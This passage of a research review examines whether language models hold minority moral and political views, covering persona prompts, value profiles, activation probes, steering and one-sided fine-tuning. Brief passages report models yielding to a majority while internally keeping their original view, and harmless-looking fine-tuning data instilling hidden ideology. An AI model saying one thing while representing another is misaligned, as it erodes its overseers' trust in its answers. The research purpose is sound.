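Training raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 28.1% to 37.6% and Mistral's from 27.4% to 38.9%, but all three models still got about three in five answers wrong. The sample questions in the paper have three real answers plus "refused", and guessing among the three real answers would be right a third of the time.

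The jump in accuracy on politics probably came from the models switching from one constant answer to a more popular one. All three models started at exactly 13.8%, as expected if each gave nearly everybody the same answer, and Mistral finished at 47.2%. In an intermediate test with one earlier answer in the prompt, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points, the values that two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would produce. Such a switch would raise accuracy without helping the models tell respondents apart or predict dissenters' answers.

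The paper's breakdown by type of persona also conflicts with its main result, because the breakdown shows no improvement on politics for Llama. If the breakdown is right, Llama's average after training is about 36%, not 41%.

Mistral's figures are consistent, so they are a better guide to whether the method helps dissenters in particular. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 38.2% for incongruous personas and from 28.5% to 40.6% for congruous ones. The models were bad at predicting almost everybody. The gap between the two kinds of persona was small to begin with and didn't close, although Chu and colleagues present the system as a remedy for incongruity.

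### Moral dilemmas with divided juries

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested moral judgments directly in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite the posts in neutral language, dropped any that it could still recognise as coming from the forum, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. Each judgment is a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) with a written reason.

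For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many judgments as people had given, about 32 on average. They then compared the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the percentage from the model. If these were 60% and 90%, the gap would be 30 points.

| Method | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no persona | 25 |
| Personas with a stated age and gender | 29 |
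| Personas with age, gender and politics inferred from Reddit activity | 27 |
| Panel of ten models | 22 |
| Sampled value profiles | 8 |

Prompting with personas did slightly worse than prompting the better models without one. This fits the weak results for demographic prompts on opinion surveys, although age and gender are among the least informative traits for a moral question.

A gap of 25 points is about what a program would get by always reporting a 50/50 split, because the dilemmas are spread about evenly between unanimity and an even split. Unlike that program, the models match people's judgments where people agree with each other and go wrong where people are divided. On the most contested dilemmas, the GPT models' gap was about 34 points, and the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

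The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values in each written reason and sorted them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. The two lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. We should expect some narrowing when comparing ten models with thousands of commenters, since one person answering 32 times would also repeat themselves. But asking the same model repeatedly in search of unusual moral reasons would mostly produce appeals to autonomy, care and well-being.

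### Sampling values instead of people

The last row of the table comes from dynamic moral profiling, a method from Russo and colleagues. They counted how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons, overall and for each topic, such as family or work. For each answer, they drew a new profile at random from the topic's distribution and prompted the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to one.

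The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3%. On contested dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5. The share of the ten values the models used most dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%, so their reasons also became more varied, though still less varied than people's.

Randomness could explain part of the profiles' match with human verdicts. Where the majority is only 50% to 60%, tossing a coin for each verdict would miss the human split by about five points on average, as the profiles did. Any prompt that made the model's verdicts vary enough would look good on those dilemmas. But a coin would do badly on dilemmas where most people agree, so randomness alone can't explain an average gap of 8 points across all the dilemmas. Profiles drawn in the same way from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, didn't help,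 which suggests that the specific values matter. Using profiles from the wrong topic would have tested this more directly.

The test is also somewhat circular, because the profiles draw on people's reasons from the whole dataset, including their reasons about the test dilemmas. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) shows an easy way to avoid this. It estimates each group's value profile from 5% of the data and reserves the rest for later analysis.

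Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence, in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, that a person's values predict their ratings better than their demographic traits do. They gave a language model some of a person's earlier ratings and had it write a short description of the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the same person's other ratings from this description. They also trained versions that were given the person's demographic traits, the earlier ratings themselves, or nothing about the person, and compared how much each kind of information improved the predictions.

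The earlier ratings helped most. The value descriptions kept more than 70% of that benefit on the four large datasets, and they beat a full set of demographic traits on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicted opinions very well. Demographics added little on the other four, which covered hate speech, toxic language, British political opinion and preferences between chatbot replies. The last two datasets are small, so their results are noisy.

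Describing values therefore seems to work better than describing people, except on questions that divide the parties. For the activist, the description "puts reliable power for poor and sick people above the speed of cutting emissions" bears directly on coal plants and doesn't bring in what other activists think. But writing it requires knowing her values or having enough of her earlier answers to infer them, while a demographic label requires neither. The evidence on moral judgments in particular is also weaker than it looks, because ValuePrism, the moral dataset that Sorensen and colleagues used, has no individual human raters. The researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person.

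### Does the prompt supply the view?

A sceptic can object that a detailed enough prompt supplies the view instead of bringing it out. If the prompt says that the activist opposes closing coal plants and the model writes that she does, the model has shown only that it can paraphrase. This objection applies to the 2024 experiment, in which the prompt always stated the stance. A model that can't follow a stated view is unlikely to produce it when the prompt leaves it out, but following a stated view doesn't show that the model could.

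The objection applies less to value profiles. A prompt that gives honesty a weight of 0.5 and family a weight of 0.3 contains no verdict on whether someone should have told her sister about an affair. The model has to work out a verdict, which researchers can compare with what people said. Inferred descriptions fall in between. One for a hate-speech task might mention "discomfort with stereotyping", which comes close to specifying how the person will rate a comment containing a stereotype.

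A sceptic should want evidence of something that the prompt didn't contain. For example, two activists might both oppose closing coal plants today, one because they fear power cuts and the other because they think the government would be breaking a promise to mining towns. A researcher could give the model one of these reasons in a prompt and then ask it about new cases.

| New case | Fears power cuts | Wants the promise kept |
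|---|---|---|
| Close a coal plant after a nuclear plant has replaced its output | Accepts | Opposes |
| Close a gas plant that employs almost nobody but powers a city's hospitals | Opposes | Accepts |

A model that has only the stance would give the same answers for the two activists, but one that also has the reasons behind it should reverse its answers between the columns.

There is some evidence that stating a value in the prompt affects a model's answers to new questions. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) had models endorse or reject a moral value, such as utilitarianism, and then gave them a political questionnaire. Their political answers shifted considerably, in ways that depended on the value. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. Their model, which had already been trained on similar judgments, gave "moral" a 92% probability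 when a short profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% when the profile stressed the collective good. Neither profile mentions vaccines. These results don't show that the models' answers match those of people who hold the value.

The choice of dilemmas matters because in many of them the reason can be inferred from the verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, uses dilemmas in which either of two competing values can support either option. Whether to close a coal plant could be such a dilemma. Concern for the poor can support keeping the plant open, to prevent power cuts, or closing it, because poor people often live close to the pollution. With such dilemmas, researchers can check separately whether a model reaches the right verdict and whether it has the right reason.

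A model that passes such tests might still be building the view from scratch, because a capable model can work out many consequences of a reason it is given without having learned anything from the people who hold that view. This may not matter to a user who wants to hear the best case for keeping coal plants open, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how real dissenters think or whether their view survived post-training.

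As with Mormons and coffee, researchers can tell the difference by asking about details that don't follow from the prompt. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions of whole blood, but their organisation leaves the use of some products made from blood to each member's conscience. If a prompt mentions only the objection to transfusions, reasoning from the prompt would probably lead to the opposite conclusion, so a model that gets this exception right has very likely learned it from text about Jehovah's Witnesses. Researchers would need to collect similar details from the climate activist and others like her, and general surveys reach too few such people to provide any.

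## Do models know minority views that they do not express?

A model that never gives a minority answer may still contain information about the people who do. Researchers look for this information by asking the model to state percentages or by training a probe on its activations. Both methods usually match survey results more closely than the model's ordinary answers do. This is only limited evidence that models know minority views they do not express, because most of it concerns whole groups such as Republicans or Southerners, and a method can match a group well while missing its dissenters.

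### Describing a group and answering as one

Meister and colleagues tested how well five post-trained models could match the opinions of groups named in the prompt. They used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and 235 that asked how likely people were to read a particular book, so the results concern opinions and tastes, not moral judgments. The table shows the average total variation between the models' answers and the real answers.

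| | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Equal shares | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Every model did best when it stated percentages. The next-token probabilities did worse than assigning equal shares to every answer, so judging the models by those probabilities alone would have suggested that they had learned almost nothing about the groups.

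Part of the gap between the first two columns is sampling noise. Thirty answers can only approximate a distribution, so even a perfect sampler would have had an error of 0.115. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors usually do, a perfect sampler drawing from GPT-4's stated percentages would score about 0.26. Noise would then explain about half of GPT-4's gap, but less than a third of Opus's.

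The main problem with the two OpenAI models' next-token probabilities was overconfidence. Making the probabilities less extreme reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296. This adjustment doesn't change the order of the options, so the models had ranked them fairly well but had given the less popular ones too little probability. Llama's error fell only to 0.469, which suggests that its probabilities had other problems too.

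On the American questions, GPT-4's stated percentages were more accurate than the guesses of crowdworkers about the same groups' answers, with an error of 0.204 compared with 0.250. But people are poor at guessing what the other party thinks, and Meister and colleagues point out that nobody should base a survey on such guesses.

Some information seems to be missing from the models altogether. When asked to answer for Democrats on how likely they were to read a book, the models chose "very unlikely" 13% of the time, while real Democrats chose it 33% of the time. The error shrank considerably when the prompt included Democrats' real answers to five similar questions. Meister and colleagues take such improvements as a sign that the examples supplied information the models lacked.

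### Knowledge or an even guess?

Liu and colleagues call a model's stated percentages its "knowledge" and its next-token probabilities its "behavior". The two favour different answers on about 37% of World Values Survey questions. If the stated percentages contain more knowledge, they should favour a country's most common answer more often than the next-token probabilities do.

Liu and colleagues scored each model's top answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the country's most common answer. The average across the three models was 0.79, whether the top answer came from the model's stated percentages or from its next-token probabilities. The stated percentages had better overall alignment (0.86 against 0.78) because they were spread more like human answers. On a scale from 0 (all answers fall on one option) to 1 (answers are spread equally), human opinion scored 0.77, the stated percentages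 0.83 to 0.87, and the next-token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

The stated percentages are therefore more evenly spread across the options than real opinion, which matters for rare views. Suppose 1% of a country holds some moral view and a model's estimate is 5%, five times too high. The model may have learned that a few people hold the view, or it may just tend to give every option a few percent.

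The same tendency helps explain the odd result for Mongolia in the first section. Opinion there is almost evenly divided, which gave Mongolia the second-best match with one Olmo model's stated percentages.

Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to mix the two distributions:

mixture = w × next-token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They choose the weight w so that the mixture usually has the same top answer as the model's own output. Across six models and three datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 72% to 96%, but the total variation distance from human opinion also grew, from 0.288 to 0.338. With the mixture, Mongolia fell to tenth place for the same Olmo model. The mixture gives researchers a more honest summary, but because the mixing happens outside the model, it doesn't change the model's answers to users.

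They also compared the alignment scores with results from a separate test of everyday cultural knowledge, which covers 11 of the countries. If the stated percentages reflect knowledge, they should match opinion best in the countries where the model scores highest on this test. The link between alignment and test scores was stronger for the next-token probabilities than for the stated percentages in 9 of 12 comparisons. With only 11 countries, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that stated percentages are the better guide to what a model has learned.

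### Reading opinions from activations

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it does not depend on how the model expresses an opinion. The models in these studies process text through about 32 layers, each of which updates the activations. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, trained probes to predict the survey answers of 22 American demographic groups. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a prompt that named a group and asked a survey question, and recorded the activations x. For each answer option k, the probe learns a list of weights θ(k), and it predicts the share of the group choosing that option as

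P(k) = exp(θ(k) · x) / Σ exp(θ(j) · x)

where the sum runs over all the options. The researchers tested the probes on questions they had left out of the training data. The probes' error, measured by KL divergence from the real answers, was 52% to 66% lower than that of the model's own next-token probabilities. This was about as good as fine-tuning, at nearly one three-hundredth of the computing cost.

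Probe accuracy rose rapidly in the middle of the network, around layers 10 to 15, and then stayed about the same up to the last layer. The information was therefore still available just before the unembedding. To check whether the unembedding caused the gap, the researchers fine-tuned only that step, which recovered most of the improvement.

The fine-tuning and probe results are less independent than they look, because both experiments fit the same kind of formula to real survey answers. An unembedding calculates probabilities the same way the probe does, but with one list of weights per token instead of one per answer option. The experiments show that a simple formula can turn the final activations into good predictions, but part of that accuracy may come from the survey answers used in training.

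A probe could greatly reduce the KL divergence just by learning that groups are rarely unanimous. Suppose that 70% of a group says yes to a question and 30% says no, while the model's probabilities are 98% and 2%. The KL divergence is 0.58. Replacing the model's answer with an even split, which contains no information about the group or the question, reduces the divergence to 0.08, or by 86%. KL divergence heavily penalises a model that gives a common answer almost no probability, so any method that removes overconfidence will improve the score.

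But removing overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because a probe on an early layer could learn to remove it too. The improvement from the early to the middle layers suggests that the middle layers contain information about the questions, the groups or both.

Election forecasts provide some further support. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied six national elections and examined how persona descriptions activate components that represent political parties in seven models. Forecasts based on these components were sometimes better than those based on the models' outputs.

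### Switching the group inside the model

Jahanparast and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probes found. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable. They applied it to the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another, and found features that activate almost only when the prompt mentions a particular group.

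Then they switched the features. When a prompt was about Southerners, for instance, they turned off the features for the South and turned on those for the Northeast. The model's answers moved towards the ones it gives for Northeasterners. Over 17 such switches, the answers moved on average about 44% of the way to those the model gives for the other group.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the features changed the answers. However, the researchers measured success against the model's answers for the new group, not the group's survey answers. A perfect score would mean that switching features works as well as naming the new group in the prompt. If the model's answers about Northeasterners are stereotyped, a successful switch will reproduce the stereotype.

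### Can a probe tell one group from another?

A probe can also have a low average error without capturing the differences between groups. If most Americans accept some behaviour, a probe can do well by predicting "mostly acceptable" for everyone, including members of a small church that condemns it.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this with 169 groups defined by pairs of traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their real survey answers were, and how far apart the model's activations were when the prompt described them. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances shows whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues made a similar comparison using only the final layer, whereas Robbani searched more than a thousand places inside Mistral 7B, mostly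 attention heads.

In some heads, the arrangement was fairly accurate. The correlation, corrected for picking the best of many locations, was about 0.6 both for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income. It was only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. Some of the match comes from the wording of the labels, since groups with similar labels often have similar opinions. After Robbani removed this effect, a clear match remained for five of the six pairs of traits, but what remained for race and religion, which define many small communities with distinctive moral views, could have been due to chance.

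Robbani then trained a probe on one of the best heads and tested it on groups that it had not seen in training. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers were, but on individual questions they showed almost nothing about which groups agreed more than others. A baseline that ignored the group came even closer to the survey. The probe's advantage over the model's answers is therefore little evidence of what the model has learned about any particular group. The probe read only 128 numbers from a single head, so a probe that read more of the activations might separate the groups better.

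Although the information was easy to read in the model's activations, it barely affected the model's answers. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the predicted opinions changed by less than 2% of their error, and not consistently towards the new group's real opinions. Robbani also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. This had the clearest effect for a pair of traits that the model arranged poorly, and no reliable effect for the pair it arranged best.

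### Does partisan structure survive post-training?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, which is the important comparison for minority views. The study concerns party politics, which only partly overlaps with moral disagreement, on topics such as abortion.

Tam used a probe she had trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe found a direction in the post-trained model's layer 18 activations that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Given one random tweet from each party, it ranks the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. She then gave the base model and the post-trained model 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, historical events, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak, and measured where each sentence's activations fell along this direction.

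| | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 |
| Post-trained model | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 |

The texts changed along with the scores. When completing sentences, the base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and universal public health insurance "a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model called abortion a complex topic and gave arguments for and against. It produced similarly balanced text on every political prompt.

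Tam also identified five features in the activations that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 prompts in the post-trained model.

This contrast is smaller than it sounds. Her autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each prompt and sets the other 32,704 to zero, so a feature set to zero may have been weak rather than absent. The political features were also rare in the base model. The feature for attacks on Biden was active on a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another was active on six prompts, including one each about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

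In a final experiment, Tam pushed the activations along individual features while the models wrote. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when pushed along the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative when pushed along the progressive one. The post-trained model's text stayed balanced under the same pushes, even though the strongest were more than three times as large as its whole range of scores. She concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text the model writes.

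The main limitation is that Tam fitted the direction only to the post-trained model. The base model may represent partisanship along a different direction, and she acknowledges that its scores on the fitted direction don't measure how partisan it is. The fall from 1.753 to 0.399 therefore doesn't measure how much partisan content post-training removed or suppressed. Measuring that would require a second probe, fitted to the base model. The evidence that the post-trained model still represents partisanship doesn't depend on the comparison, because the probe separates the two parties' tweets within that model.

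The direction also measures more than politics. The post-trained model's average score, 0.169, is on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam traced 68% of this score to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most responds to numbered lists and formal citations, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. Because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, a probe for a minority moral view could learn the style of the websites where people defend it.

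Her claim that post-training cuts the connection is probably too strong. In earlier work on the same post-trained model, Tam shifted the activations along the whole partisan direction instead of one feature, and the model sometimes reversed its stance. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports moving models' responses towards liberal or conservative views by changing the activations of selected attention heads. The connection seems too weak for a single feature to overcome the model's tendency to give balanced answers, but a broader change to the activations can still shift its stance.

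### Moral concerns before and after post-training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity covers ideas of purity and degradation, so it could partly explain why someone objects to gambling or thinks that killing animals pollutes the killer.

The researchers gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short scenarios in which somebody violates one of the five foundations. For each foundation, they computed a direction by taking the average activations for its scenarios and subtracting the average for the other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than other posts.

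All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, so the moral structure arises when a model learns to predict text. But the separation is sometimes slight. The paper's lower bound is a 55% chance of ranking a post about the foundation above another post, compared with 50% for guessing.

Post-training changed the foundations differently in each family of models. The researchers also shifted the activations along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire, and measured how much the ratings changed.

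| | Change in how well foundations separate | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 | Rose from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 | Rose from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Fell to between a half and a quarter |

Post-training made these moral concerns easier to bring out in two of the models and harder in the third. The larger Qwen models also became less responsive to steering. Post-training evidently affects moral structure differently in different models.

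The Llama result seems to contradict Tam's. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but post-training made the model more responsive to steering in the moral foundations study and unresponsive in Tam's. The most likely reason is the form of the answer. The moral foundations questionnaire required a rating, whereas Tam's prompts let the post-trained model list arguments on both sides. The moral foundations study also steered along a direction for a whole foundation, while Tam steered along single features. If the form of the answer explains the difference, the post-trained model's neutrality is partly a matter of how it writes its answers, and a question that rules out two-sided answers should reveal more.

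People who share a moral concern can hold opposing moral positions. Both sides of the debate over assisted dying appeal to care, some for patients who are suffering and others for people who might feel pressure to die. A model that represents care well has the concept both sides use, but doesn't necessarily know their positions. Similarly, steering a model towards sanctity may raise its ratings on questions about purity, but this doesn't show that it can produce Jehovah's Witnesses' specific objection to blood transfusions.

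### From readable to retrievable

Most probe experiments show only that a probe can predict survey answers from the model's activations. This could happen in several ways even if no one could get the model to express the view.

The probe may have learned part of the answer from its training data. Jahanparast and colleagues tested it on new questions, which rules out simple memorisation, but it could still have learned general patterns, such as how evenly people usually divide. A probe tested on new groups could have learned how people in general answered each question. A stricter test would leave both the group and the topic out of the training data, and compare the probe with one trained on a much simpler model's activations for the same prompts. If the simpler model's activations worked as well, the original probe would be getting its information from the wording and the survey data.

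Probes trained without labels would avoid this problem. *Silent Dissent* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which such probes recovered the truth even when the prompt told the model to answer falsely. The paper finds that models working in a group still represent their original premise after they have yielded to the majority. This resembles the situation of a minority view after post-training, but the experiments concern facts, where the probe has a correct answer to recover. A contested moral question has many answers, and nothing in the activations identifies one of them as the view of a given minority.

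Good average accuracy also hides failures on rare views. If 3% of a group holds a view and a probe predicts 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.58 for the overconfident model in the earlier example. A probe could underestimate the size of every small minority by two-thirds and still reduce the average error by more than half.

Even a perfect prediction would show only that the model contains a fact about the population. As the first section noted, this doesn't mean it can argue for the view. Conversely, a model trained on many of the Jehovah's Witnesses' pamphlets and no surveys could contain their reasons for refusing blood but not how many Witnesses there are. None of the experiments with percentages or probes tests whether the model can argue for a view or apply it to a new case.

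The steering experiments come closest because they change what the model says. The table shows how well each kind of evidence withstands these objections.

| Evidence | Could the training data have supplied the result? | Does the information affect the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages (Meister and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | No, unless the prompt includes real percentages | Often not, since the top answers differ on 37% of questions |
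| Probes and group features (Jahanparast and colleagues) | Partly for the probes, less so for the features | Yes, when researchers switch the features |
| Probe on one attention head (Robbani) | Probably, since ignoring the group works better | Hardly at all |
| Partisan direction (Tam) | Partly, since it also reflects the style of tweets | Yes in the base model, but single features fail after post-training |
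| Moral foundations (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*) | Less likely, since the labels are kinds of moral concern and not survey answers | Yes, on a questionnaire |

A direct test would steer a model toward a minority view and check whether it reproduces unseen details that distinguish that view from similar ones. Suppose a post-trained model won't write convincingly as someone who believes that killing pollutes the killer. Researchers could collect passages by people who hold this belief, set aside everything about laboratory-grown meat, and find the direction in the model's activations that separates the remaining passages from other writing about animals. They could then steer the model along this direction while it writes about laboratory-grown meat, and compare its verdict and reasons with those in the passages they set aside. Steering just as strongly along a direction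 for concern about animal suffering would show whether any strong steering has the same effect. Repeating the experiment on the base model would show whether post-training had made the view harder to elicit.

A failure in the post-trained model would also be informative, because one-sided training can weaken even a model's ability to recognise the opposing view. But the test needs a fair amount of text by people who hold the belief, which is hard to find for the rarest views. It also needs access to the model's activations, which only the developers have for the closed models that most people use. Outsiders can still ask those models for percentages and try better prompts.

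## Does training a model towards one side stop it from taking the other?

Training a model to favour one moral outlook could change only its default answers, or it could also make the model worse at giving the opposite outlook when prompted. The second outcome would be far more serious for minorities, because a narrow default does little harm as long as a prompt can override it. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of this training, since developers change many things at once during post-training. Dierking and colleagues instead trained models towards one side of a disagreement themselves, and tested during training whether the models could still take the other side.

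### Training towards one pole

The questions come from CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite poles of one of six dimensions the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures.

| Dimension | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Defend your view against a team leader | Defer to the leader's judgment |
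| Group and individual | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty | Leave travel plans open | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and free time | Value status and earnings |
| Time | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour future benefits |
| Enjoyment | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its own sake |

Some of these are moral disagreements, such as whether loyalty to the group comes before personal choice. Others, such as how firmly to plan a trip, are closer to differences of temperament. None of the 12 poles is a rare view, so the experiments test how one-sided training affects an opposing view but not how it affects a rare one. Views that seldom appear in the training text may fare worse.

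For each pole, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to choose the action that fits that pole, for a total of 12 runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini), RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini before this one-sided training. All the training questions were multiple choice. The researchers held out every question about work and family, along with a third of the questions on the other topics, and tested the models on these.

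### "Can't" and "won't"

The tests used two prompts besides the default. The steering prompt describes one pole as a principle and instructs the model to follow it in its answer, even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. The recognition prompt gives the same description but asks only which of the two actions fits it better.

For each prompt, the researchers showed the two actions in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each action's letter. A question counts as steerable only if the model favours the requested action under both steering prompts, one for each pole. It counts as recognised only if the model picks the right action for both descriptions. A model that always chooses the individualist action therefore scores zero on both tests, even though half its answers are right.

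Suppose a model trained towards individualism is asked whether a teacher should grade students individually or as a group, and it chooses individual grading even when the steering prompt tells it to put the group first. A recognition test then asks the model which option puts the group first. If it picks individual grading, Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure, because the model apparently can't identify the answer that fits the view. If it picks group grading but still doesn't give that answer under the steering prompt, they call it a "won't" failure. A more forceful prompt might overcome a "won't" failure, but it doesn't help a model that matches the description to the wrong answer.

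### What the training took away

Before the one-sided training, 88% of Llama's test questions were steerable and 76% were recognised. After 48 supervised fine-tuning updates, each on a single question, 27% were steerable. By the end of training, 0.9% were steerable and 11% were recognised, and with the default prompt Llama chose the trained side's action on almost every question.

The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which the training had left out, and steerability there was about 1%. The models had evidently learned a general preference rather than a list of answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an even wider spread. A model fine-tuned on harmless-looking, right-leaning material about economics attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences.

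Most of the steering failures were "can't" failures. The final percentages imply that Llama neither recognised both poles nor followed both instructions on at least 88% of the questions. On roughly 10%, it recognised both poles but didn't follow both instructions.

The DPO runs show that a model can have a one-sided default and remain steerable. Every setting moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side, but steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (a β of 0.5) and fell below 25% with a much weaker one (a β of 20).

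RLHF on Llama gave less clear results. With the strongest penalties, the default mostly stayed on the side the model had favoured before training, but steerability and recognition still declined. These figures are less reliable than the others because the RLHF-trained models often put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters.

### Training on recognition alone

The researchers then took the final Llama models from supervised fine-tuning and trained them further on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. Although this training contained no steering prompts, steerability on unseen questions passed 90% after a few updates and ended at 95%. Without steering, the models still chose the originally trained pole on 90% of questions. The main exception was the model trained to favour nearer-term outcomes, for which this figure fell to 35%.

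The researchers repeated the experiment on survey questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, so these results concern opinions more than moral judgments. They compared very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans on politics, and atheists with Protestants on religion. They reduced each question to two opposing answers and kept it only if more than 65% of one group chose one answer and more than 65% of the other group chose the other. This left 719 political questions and 97 religious ones.

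In the table, "default" is the share of questions on which the model gives the trained side's answer without being asked to. It starts at 50% because the researchers trained one copy towards each side and averaged the two shares.

| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDEval** default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
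| **Politics** default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| **Religion** default | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

The survey results show the main pattern more weakly. The model was not highly steerable on these questions to begin with, so it had less steerability to lose from one-sided training. Steerability fell by 15 points on politics and 10 on religion. The religion test had only 50 questions, so a 10-point drop is about five questions.

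The survey results don't support the idea that steering fails because recognition fails. On politics, one-sided training lowered steerability while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Before that training, the model followed both steering prompts on 46% of the political questions, so on at least a third of all the political questions it gave the right answers for both groups without passing the recognition test. The same happened on at least 12% of the CDEval questions. A model can evidently fail the recognition test and still have the ability the test is meant to measure, so "can't" is too strong a label for some of these failures.

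### Was the view intact but out of reach?

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training can bring them back. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model still had the capabilities after fine-tuning.

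Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner recovery test, using facts, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of invented people until it answered questions about them almost perfectly, then trained it on new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%. After they retrained it on half of the original people, its accuracy on the other half was at least 96%. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the model must have retained those facts from its original training.

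Recognition training passes this test less clearly, even though Dierking and colleagues also used unseen questions. A model can use the description in the prompt and a general rule learned from other questions to identify which action puts the group first. Good answers about work and family may therefore come from the new training.

A better test would restore the view without giving the model any new examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, did this for facts. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it stopped recalling many old ones. They then subtracted the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, and most of the old facts came back. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. This edit can't teach the model anything, since it only removes part of what fine-tuning added.

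Their explanation may also fit one-sided training. When the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, the updates shift the model's internal states in a common direction, which hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. In one-sided training, every example also pushes the model the same way. If this only hides the opposing view, the same edit should make the one-sided Llama models steerable again.

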